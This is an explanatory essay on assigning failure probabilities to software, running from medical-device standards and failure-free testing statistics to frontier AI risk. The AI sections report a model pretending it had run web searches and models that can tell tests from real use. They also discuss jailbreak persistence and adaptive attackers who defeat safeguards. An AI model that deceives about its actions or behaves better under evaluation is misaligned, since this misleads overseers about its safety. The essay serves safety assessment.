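# Assigning probabilities to software failures that cannot be estimated, from safety standards to frontier AI

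## What it means for a software failure to have a probability

Safety engineers describe a risk by how severe a harm would be and how probable it is. For software, the probability is often hard to determine. An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse has set. Software controls the rate, and that software may contain a fault nobody has found. Before the pump goes on sale, its manufacturer fills in a risk table with a row for each way the pump could endanger a patient. A doctor can usually supply the severity for each row (too much insulin can kill). But the row for "unknown software fault causes over-delivery" also needs a probability, and it is not obvious how to get one.

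In January 2025 Fresenius Kabi USA began writing to hospitals about two such faults in its Ivenix pump system, according to *Update on Alert*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a nurse started a secondary infusion at the exact moment the primary one finished, the pump would complete the secondary infusion, switch back to the primary, and keep pumping at the old rate until someone stopped it or the bag ran dry. The other fault left the pump unable to work if someone paused the alarm sound 70 times or more during an alarm. The company had reported no injuries. It fixed both faults in version 5.10 of the software, but that version still had another. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, the screen froze if someone typed a rate that had two leading zeros, such as 0010, and exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library. It is hard to see what probability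 an engineer could have assigned to this failure before anyone had typed such a rate.

### Risk, hazard and harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices. *Medical devices* (Department of Standards Malaysia, 2009) reproduces the 2007 edition, which defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (AAMI, 2019), the American adoption of the 2019 edition that replaced this one, keeps both components of risk. ISO's companion guidance (2020) still has a clause headed "Risks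 for which probability cannot be estimated".

One of the standard's examples illustrates the difference between a hazard, a hazardous situation and harm. A patient carrying a static charge touches an insulin pump, and the discharge disables both the pump and its alarms. The hazard is the electrical discharge. The hazardous situation is a patient with high blood sugar who is getting no insulin and does not know it. The harm ranges from minor organ damage to coma and death.

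The probability of harm is P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, multiplied by P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over-delivery happens in 1 infusion out of 10,000 and that 1 over-delivery in 20 seriously injures the patient. The probability of serious injury is then 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or five serious injuries per million infusions. Each grade of harm has its own P2. If 1 over-delivery in 500 is fatal, the probability of death is 0.0001 × 0.002, or two deaths per ten million infusions. Fixing the code lowers P1, and P2 is lower when a nurse notices the error quickly.

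Without a value for P1, we can say only that the probability of serious injury per infusion is at most P2, which is 1 in 20. Setting P1 to one gives this bound. Manufacturers also assume that software failure has a probability of one when they classify their software under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software.

Only P1 and P2 are multiplied together. The 2007 text contains a warning against reading "combination" in the definition of risk as probability times severity. Manufacturers typically place each risk on a grid instead. One sample grid in the standard has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

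### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

The probability box is easy to fill in for some faults. An integrated circuit in the pump will eventually fail, and a supplier who has watched thousands of identical circuits can state how often they do. The standard classes this as a random fault. Software has no such faults because, as BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* points out, it does not fail randomly through wear and tear.

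Software failures are systematic, meaning that they are caused by a mistake in design or code and occur whenever particular conditions recur. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, a July 2025 notice, describes two sequences of programming steps and alarms, either of which could make the pump unresponsive. Every pump running the affected software version had the fault from the day that version was installed. A spare pump protects a ward against a burnt-out circuit, but much less against a software fault, because the spare runs the same code and will fail on the same sequence.

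Hardware can also fail systematically. One of the standard's examples is a fuse for which someone specified the wrong rating. The useful distinction is therefore between failures caused by wear and failures caused by error, and all software failures are caused by error. According to the 2007 text, the rates of such failures are hard to estimate because measuring them takes a great deal of data and money, and because engineers have not agreed on a method.

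### How fixed code can have a failure rate

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still have a probability of failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) attributes this probability to the assessor not knowing which inputs and conditions trigger a failure, or which inputs the program will receive in service.

Engineers call the distribution of those future inputs the operational profile. The idea goes back to the software engineer John Musa and his co-authors. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) describes them as treating a program as a set of "run types", each with its own probability of occurring. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting input x, which is determined by the users. Let w(x), which is determined by the code, be 1 if the program responds dangerously to x and 0 if it does not. The failure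 probability is then the sum, over all inputs, of p(x) × w(x). *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same scheme to programs that use random numbers by counting the random seed as one more input.

Two imaginary hospitals show how much the failure rate depends on p. In one, nurses start the second drug well before the first runs out, and the timing that triggers the failure occurs in 1 infusion out of 100,000. In the other, nurses wait for the first infusion to end and start the second straight away, so that timing occurs in 1 out of 500. The software is identical, but the second hospital's failure rate is 200 times higher. Until the repair arrived, the advice to Ivenix users was to make sure the primary infusion had some volume left before starting the secondary, which removes the dangerous input from the profile without changing the code.

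The profile also needs estimating, usually from a log of past use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on groups of language models working together, sorts demands into categories, estimates a failure probability for each, and weights each category by its share of use. When the log is short, the shares are uncertain too, so the paper builds on the imprecise Dirichlet model, a statistical method that gives a range for each share. In the model's usual form, a category that appears m times in a log of M demands has a share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small constant chosen beforehand. With s = 2 and a log of 98 infusions, none of them with the bad timing, the share of badly timed infusions lies between zero and 2%. Lowering the upper end to 0.02% would take a log of 9,998 infusions, again with none badly timed.

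### Per demand, per hour, and two meanings of probability

A failure probability needs a unit. Some functions act only when called on, such as an alarm that must sound when a tube is blocked. For these, engineers use the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, treats this as the probability that the function is unavailable when required. Other functions, such as flow control, run all the time, and a failure rate per hour suits them better. An hourly rate also fits the American National Standards Institute's definition of software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts this definition.

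Converting between failures per demand and failures per hour requires the rate of demands. If an alarm fails on 1 blockage in 1,000, it misses one blockage per 50,000 hours of pumping in a ward with a blockage every 50 hours, and one per 5,000 hours in a ward with a blockage every 5 hours. The hourly failure rate is ten times higher in the second ward, even though the alarm is the same. A failure figure is almost useless for comparison without both its unit and the demand rate.

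"Probability" can mean a long-run frequency, the fraction of infusions that would go wrong if the same pattern of use continued indefinitely. It can also mean a degree of belief, or how confident an assessor is on the evidence available. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a release contains a certain fault, and that the fault, if present, would spoil 10 infusions in 100,000. Multiplying gives 3 in 100,000. That number describes the engineer's state of knowledge and is a reasonable basis for a decision, but no pump fails at that rate. The frequency is 10 in 100,000 if the fault is present and zero if it is absent.

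A frequency and a degree of belief look the same when entered in a single probability box, though the evidence behind them differs. The 2007 text of ISO 14971 lists seven common ways to estimate a probability. They include historical data, experiments and reports from products already in use, all of which can supply frequencies. The last is expert judgement, which the standard allows on its own when the other methods fail. Counting failures can show that a claimed frequency is wrong, but an expert's belief about one release is much harder to check. The best available test is how accurate the same expert has been on many similar questions.

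### Three reasons the number may be missing

Sometimes the failure rate is too low to estimate from the available observations. In a hospital group that runs 200,000 infusions a year, a fault that appears once in ten million infusions would take 50 years, on average, to show up. More data would solve this in principle, but failure-free testing becomes impractical long before it can support the rates that safety engineers would like to claim.

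In other cases data is plentiful but describes conditions that no longer hold. Moving a pump with a long hospital record into patients' homes changes p, and issuing a new version of its software changes w. A million failure-free infusions with the old version in hospitals are some evidence about the new version in homes, but how much is a matter of judgement, and collecting more data from the old conditions does not help.

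The remaining difficulty concerns the list of things that could happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. The device standard has an example that fits: the agent that causes BSE, or mad cow disease, was a recognised danger, but knowledge of its infectivity was too imprecise for anyone to quantify the risk of transmission. Carpenter and colleagues then turn to a stronger condition that John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", in which nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. Here, they argue, probability loses much of its meaning, because its usual axioms presuppose events that someone can describe and tell apart. (They acknowledge that not every probability theorist accepts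 those axioms.)

Adding a line for "anything else" to a list makes the probabilities add up to one, but it does not help much with risk, because risk also depends on severity. In the simple insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues use, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. The analyst therefore needs both a rate of events and a distribution of losses per event, and nobody can draw that distribution for "anything else".

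This last problem is mild for an infusion pump. In its 2014 guidance on these devices, the FDA sorts the dangers of the whole system into four kinds: delivery errors, the wrong therapy, contamination and traumatic injury. Engineers may never list every software fault that could cause an over-delivery, but they know what an over-delivery is and what it does to a patient.

### Frontier AI and deliberate misuse

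Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the safety engineer's definition of risk, the probability and severity of harm to people, to these systems. Carpenter and colleagues give examples of catastrophic harms, including a malicious group that builds a biological or cyber weapon it could not have built unaided, autonomous systems that act outside human oversight, and the destabilisation of an economy or a political system. All three reasons for a missing probability apply here. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The conditions of use keep changing, since what a model can do depends, as Ziosi and colleagues note, on its context, the prompts it receives and the tools and other systems connected to it. And the possible outcomes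 cannot all be listed, though this is a bigger problem for some kinds of harm than for others. Analysts can at least describe an AI-assisted biological attack, which puts it nearer to Knight's kind of uncertainty than to the radical kind.

An operational profile cannot account for misuse, because it describes people who use a system for their own purposes and hit a fault by accident, while an attacker looks for the fault. Suppose a pump has a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in ten million infusions. Someone who knows of the flaw and has access to the pump can trigger it every time, so the one in ten million figure does not apply to the attack. Medical device engineers have already met this problem. The 2007 text lists sabotage and tampering beside software failure among the things whose probability is very hard to estimate. When Fresenius Kabi corrected an earlier version of the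 Ivenix software in August 2024, FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* listed a security weakness open to a "threat actor" alongside ordinary faults such as an unresponsive screen.

The probability of a failure depends on a user's persistence as well as their knowledge. Suppose a language model's safeguard wrongly lets through 1 harmful request in 1,000. A user who makes one such request by accident has a 0.1% chance of getting through, but if someone makes 5,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether anyone wants to try, how long they would keep trying, and whether they could do anything harmful with the answer.

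## How much failure-free testing can prove

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run the software many times and count the failures. But safety-critical software usually passes every test by the time it is ready for release, so the count is zero. Engineers then need to know how low a failure probability they can claim from a given number of passed tests.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose engineers block the tube of an infusion pump n times, and the alarm sounds every time. If the alarm fails with the same probability p on each blockage, independently of the others, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). So if p were 3/n or more, the probability of n successes would be at most 0.05, and the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. For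 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or 46,000 at 99% confidence. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The requirement for aircraft flight control can be much stricter, at one failure in a billion flight hours. Supporting that at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years.

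The 95% is the success rate of the method over many uses, not the probability that p is below 3/n for this particular alarm. To calculate that probability, an assessor must also specify what they believed about p before the test. If they considered every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability that p exceeds 3/n is (1 − 3/n)^(n+1), which is also about 5%.

A single failure during the test raises the constant from 3.0 to 4.7. Engineers would normally fix the fault, but the fix might introduce another. In Littlewood's view, the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the successes since the last fix.

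### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids these testing times. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, but such systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten copies.

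They then turn to reliability growth models. When a program fails in testing, engineers fix the fault and continue, so the failure rate tends to fall, and a growth model extrapolates this trend to the latest version. This lets the whole debugging history count as evidence. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six bugs. On the line they fitted, each fix cuts the probability by about three quarters. If the software handles ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target allows about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs, and the line reaches that level after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and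 680,000 years.

All of this assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data, but real debugging records suggest that progress slows down. Littlewood describes a command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

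Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day in service and a test rig can feed it ten a second. This does not help with flight control, which handles ten inputs a second or more in service.

Their argument is about what engineers can demonstrate before release. Littlewood points out that some software has shown very high reliability over years of service, but nobody could have measured that reliability beforehand.

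### Independently written versions

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let a majority vote decide the output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions, a rate that testing can support. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about 3 × (0.000001)², or 3 in a trillion. For a program that runs once a second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show how much this result depends on the independence assumption. Without it, the probability of failure in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

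John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. By Butler and Finelli's account, the versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000 and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some researchers disputed the credibility of such experiments, but others reproduced the finding.

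One explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood's less obvious explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, which leads to shared failures even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on 7% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on 7 inputs in 10,000, as in the experiment. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0007² of inputs, or about 1 in 2 million. Because both fail only on hard inputs, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.07², or about 1 in 20,000, which is 100 times as often.

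Separate versions can still be worth having. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three versions brought considerable benefits on average. But engineers have no way to tell how large the benefit is in a particular system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

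### From a clean record to a forecast

People who rely on a system often care less about its failure rate than about whether it will fail in the next year. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found in 1993 that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor has no other evidence, it has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failing.

The result follows from a short Bayesian calculation. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the assessor starts with a flat prior, meaning that every rate is equally plausible. After t failure-free hours, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t. A pump with one clean year behind it has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving nine more. For 99% confidence in the next year, the record must be 99 years long. (Other priors that claim to express ignorance give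 somewhat different figures. One common choice gives 71% instead of 50%.)

An assessor who has good reasons to trust the software can justify a stronger claim from the same tests by starting from a more optimistic prior. But few people can honestly specify a whole probability distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and colleagues helped develop, needs only one or two beliefs from the assessor. It then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer of all those consistent with these beliefs.

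Suppose an assessor has studied the design of the pump's alarm and is 90% sure that it contains no faults. They want to be 95% sure that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000, because that is the hardest to detect of the rates that miss the target. After n successful demands, the weight on that rate is multiplied by e^(−n/10,000). It has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.047, because 0.047/(0.9 + 0.047) is about 5%. This takes roughly 7,500 demands, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule.

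The reduction in testing depends on the assessor's belief that the software is perfect, which the tests cannot confirm. A slightly weaker belief gives no reduction. If the assessor is 90% sure only that p is at most 1 in 10,000, the most pessimistic prior places that 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above it. No realistic test could distinguish the two values, so the assessor remains 90% sure however many tests the alarm passes. Even the stronger belief helps little with flight control, where it reduces the 3 billion hours of testing to about 750 million, or 85,000 years.

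Believing that a system is perfect is more useful when that system is a simple backup to a complicated one. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system runs on 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system stands behind it. Littlewood considers a primary system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and a backup with a 1% chance of containing any fault. He pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup fails whenever the primary does. If the primary's failures are independent of whether the backup is faulty, the probability that both fail on a demand is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. This calculation needs a much weaker assumption than the independence that Knight and Leveson rejected. But, as Burns and Littlewood discuss, one expert may have to supply both numbers, and the errors in the two estimates may be related.

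### When the numbers can be used

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues for using rough numbers where they are available. Ashmore imagines a system that fails if software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup fails at a rate of 1 in 100 and the third part at 1 in 100,000. Engineers sometimes enter an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 1 in 10^31, which makes the third part look like the weakest point. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as the third part, so the engineers should work on them first. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten would be enough to make that decision.

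Some small programs can also be tested exhaustively. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases a second on each core of an ordinary computer. At that speed, a 32-core machine can try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags (about 134 million combinations) in under four hours. Exhaustive testing needs no operational profile, because it does not matter how often each input occurs if none of them causes a failure. Ashmore admits that many programs are far too large for this, and that testing against the requirements cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong.

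Engineers who want to avoid new tests often turn to a product's operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, 30 million hours would be enough. But the rule also requires that:

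- future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones;
- the probability of failure stays constant;
- earlier inputs leave nothing in memory that affects later results;
- someone has noticed and recorded every failure;
- nothing in the surroundings affects the software without appearing in the logs.

The operating system does not meet these conditions. It carries information over from one moment to the next, so only an entire run from start-up to shutdown could count as a single trial. Hardly any two runs have the same inputs with the same timing, and the client cannot show that future runs will resemble the logged ones. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, complains that the official guidance recommends the method for operating systems in particular. The method is much better suited to software that returns to a known starting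 state after each demand, as some nuclear protection systems do.

Two of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples show how easily the conditions can be broken. Some critical software stops doing its job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occurs now and then in the new one, the software will keep failing there, even if the inputs are otherwise identical. In the other example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

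### Applying the rule to language models

If a developer samples a million queries and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be 3 per million. At a billion queries a day, that is up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. To bring the limit down to one a day, the developer would have to check 3 billion answers without finding a dangerous one. (Each dangerous answer is a hazardous situation, so the probability that it leads to harm needs a separate estimate.)

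The test also needs a grader to recognise dangerous answers, and at this scale that is usually another model. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 per million.

OpenAI has tested how well a sample of conversations predicts a model's behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and later compared the rates with those in real use. Most predictions were within a factor of five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about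 21 times higher.

That error came mostly from differences between the test system and the live one. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users had not changed their behaviour much between the two models, which is encouraging for predictions based on past inputs, though a model with new abilities might attract different uses. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better where rates had changed by half or more.

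Unlike a pump, a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better under test, in which case failure-free testing overstates its safety. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations as tests or real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem.

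This method is unlikely to catch rare failures, as the paper describing it acknowledges. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

### Extrapolating to rare outputs

A language model's answers usually involve some randomness, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to get more information from each test query. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

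Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in queries also reduces it by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460 (an exponent of 2.67), and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60 (1.78). Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in their test set and justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for maximums such as the highest flood in a century.

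They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance. To keep costs down, they mostly measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

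A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but much less satisfactory as an upper limit on a catastrophic risk, particularly when more than a quarter of forecasts miss by more than that. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far. The ten highest values can also vary a good deal from one test set to another.

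One weakness of this work was that measuring small elicitation probabilities directly took many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance sampling, an older technique for studying rare events. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

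They also showed that testing a single answer to each request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to bypass the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable words, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Innocent changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the probability for another.

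*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes the system to make its worst failures easier to forecast. The training process repeatedly uses a small set of tasks to forecast the worst case in a large set, and rewards agents whose worst cases are easier to predict, though a predictable worst case may still be very bad.

### Users who look for the failure

Every calculation so far assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones and that each is drawn independently, but attackers break both assumptions. Suppose someone posts a prompt online that defeats a model's safeguards every time. A million queries sampled the day before would probably not include it. If 50,000 people paste it in the next day, the model gives 50,000 dangerous answers, although the limit estimated from the failure-free sample was 3,000. These failures are far from independent because they all have the same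 cause, and a filter that recognises the wording would stop most of them.

Developers can try to account for attackers by testing the system against many generated attacks. If n attacks from one source all fail, the success rate of further attacks from that source is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit does not apply to attackers who use a better method. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt, whereas a real attacker can study each refusal and change the next attempt. The probability of success may then rise with each attempt, and a calculation that assumes independent attempts with a fixed success rate will be too optimistic.

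The worst-query figure that Jones and colleagues forecast is more relevant here than an average failure rate, because an attacker who finds an effective query can keep reusing it. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep calculating the figure from live traffic after release to judge how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast would then include attacks already in circulation, but not those nobody has tried yet.

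## Assuming a failure probability of one in medical device software

If testing cannot supply a failure probability, a manufacturer can assume that the software will fail. Makers of medical devices have done this for about twenty years. They set the probability of the software failure to one and look at everything that could still stop the failure from harming a patient. The official texts behind this practice differ on whether the assumption applies to the whole risk estimate or only to the decision about how carefully to develop the software.

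### How the rule developed

An early version of this assumption appears in the FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005), which listed the documents manufacturers should submit before selling a device that contains software. The agency generally regarded risk as severity multiplied by probability. But it argued that traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability of a software failure, because these failures are not random. It therefore recommended estimating the risk from severity, "assuming that the failure will occur".

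A year later the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 62304, its standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The standard, *Medical device software* (2006), required manufacturers to give their software a safety class, and they had to do more work for software that could cause more serious harm. If a hazard could arise because the software did not behave as specified, the manufacturer had to assume a 100% probability of that failure when choosing the class.

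IEC/TR 80002-1, a 2009 technical report on applying ISO 14971 to software, was closer to the FDA's position. It advised engineers to look for faults that could cause hazardous situations rather than estimate how probable those faults were. In most cases, it advised them to judge the resulting risk by severity alone.

The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the 2006 standard, replaced the part of the classification clause that contained the 100% figure. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, the standard still includes the line "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", but it applies only to determining the safety class. When manufacturers estimate the risks of the device itself, they may use more realistic values.

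### Safety classes and external controls

Under the amended standard, the manufacturer imagines that the software has failed in the worst way and asks how much protection the safeguards outside it would give. The answer determines the class:

- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or it can, but external safeguards keep the risk acceptable.
- **Class B:** the risk is unacceptable even with the external safeguards, but the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
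- **Class C:** the risk is unacceptable even with the external safeguards, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The word "unacceptable" is confusing here. Nobody could sell a device that posed an unacceptable risk, so a literal reading would leave only class A software on the market, as the Johner Institute has complained. The definitions make more sense if they describe the risk before the manufacturer accounts for safeguards inside the software or the care that went into writing it.

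External safeguards can be hardware, an independent software system or health care procedures, such as a second nurse checking the dose. A routine inside the pump's software that compares the flow rate with a safe maximum does not count, however well it works, because it is part of the program that the manufacturer assumes has failed.

The original rule was stricter. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), published by an association of the European bodies that certify medical devices, explains that only hardware could lower the class, and only by one level, from C to B or from B to A. Training, warnings in the manual and review by a doctor did not count. The amendment allows other safeguards and lets software drop from C to A in one step. Christian Kaestner, one of the experts now revising the standard, calls this change "softening" in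 slides published by Qualio, a company that sells quality management software.

The class determines how much work the standard requires. For class A, the manufacturer must test the complete software system against its requirements, keep records of the tests and document the remaining known faults. For class B, engineers must also divide the program into units, verify each one and check that they have put the units together as planned. For class C, they must also document a detailed design for every unit and its interfaces, and identify any parts they need to keep separate for safety.

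Before 2015, the system tests were compulsory only for classes B and C. Extending them to class A made sense given the looser classification, since class A can now include software that would kill a patient if an external safeguard were missing.

Each part of a program has the class of the whole by default, but Team-NB explains that a manufacturer can assign a part a lower class if it documents why that part cannot contribute to equally severe harm. For example, a pump's usage log could be in class A if the designers can show that it never interferes with flow control. They could do this by running the two on separate processors with no shared resources.

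### A pump with and without a limiter

Suppose a fault in an infusion pump's software makes it command a flow rate that is far too high, and 1 in 10 of the resulting over-deliveries seriously injures the patient, so P2 is 0.1. The manufacturer has no estimate of how often the fault will occur, so it assumes the fault will occur. Without any external safeguard, an over-delivery is then certain (P1 = 1), and the probability of serious injury is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. That risk is unacceptable, so the software is in class C.

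Now suppose the pump also has a hardware limiter, a mechanical part that caps the flow, and that it fails on 1 demand in 10,000. An over-delivery now requires both the software and the limiter to fail:

P1 = 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0001

Probability of serious injury = 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The class now depends on how much risk the manufacturer considers acceptable. IEC 62304 leaves that threshold to ISO 14971, which leaves the policy to the company's management. If the company accepts up to a 1 in 50,000 probability of serious injury, the software moves to class A. If its threshold is 1 in 1,000,000, the software remains in class C, and the limiter would have to be ten times more reliable to change that.

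The software does not end up in class B in either case, because the limiter reduces the probability of a serious injury but not its severity. A limiter that instead capped the total dose at an amount that could cause only a minor injury might move the software to class B.

The FDA's grades determine how much documentation a manufacturer must submit. Its 2005 guidance had three "levels of concern". Manufacturers were to choose a level as if there were no safeguards, and a device intended for use with a drug was likely to be at the Major level whatever its design. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced this guidance and has only two levels, Basic and Enhanced. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software failure could present a hazardous situation with a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, again assessed before any safeguards.

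The limiter therefore affects the pump's grade under the IEC's rules but not the FDA's. The table uses an assumed company limit of 1 in 50,000.

| Text | Without limiter | With limiter |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2005 | Major | Major |
| IEC 62304, 2006 | Class C | Class B |
| IEC 62304, amended 2015 | Class C | Class A |
| FDA, 2023 | Enhanced | Enhanced |

This difference matters to a company that sells in the United States, because the Enhanced level calls for a detailed software design and unit test results, neither of which IEC 62304 requires for class A. The company would have to produce both anyway, so the limiter would save it less work than the drop from class C to class A suggests.

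### What the assumption achieves

Nobody believes that the pump's software fails on every infusion. If it did, pumps without a limiter would seriously injure 20,000 patients a year in a hospital group that runs 200,000 infusions a year. If the software instead fails once in 10,000 infusions, the group would have 20 over-deliveries and about two serious injuries a year without the limiter, and one serious injury in about 5,000 years with it.

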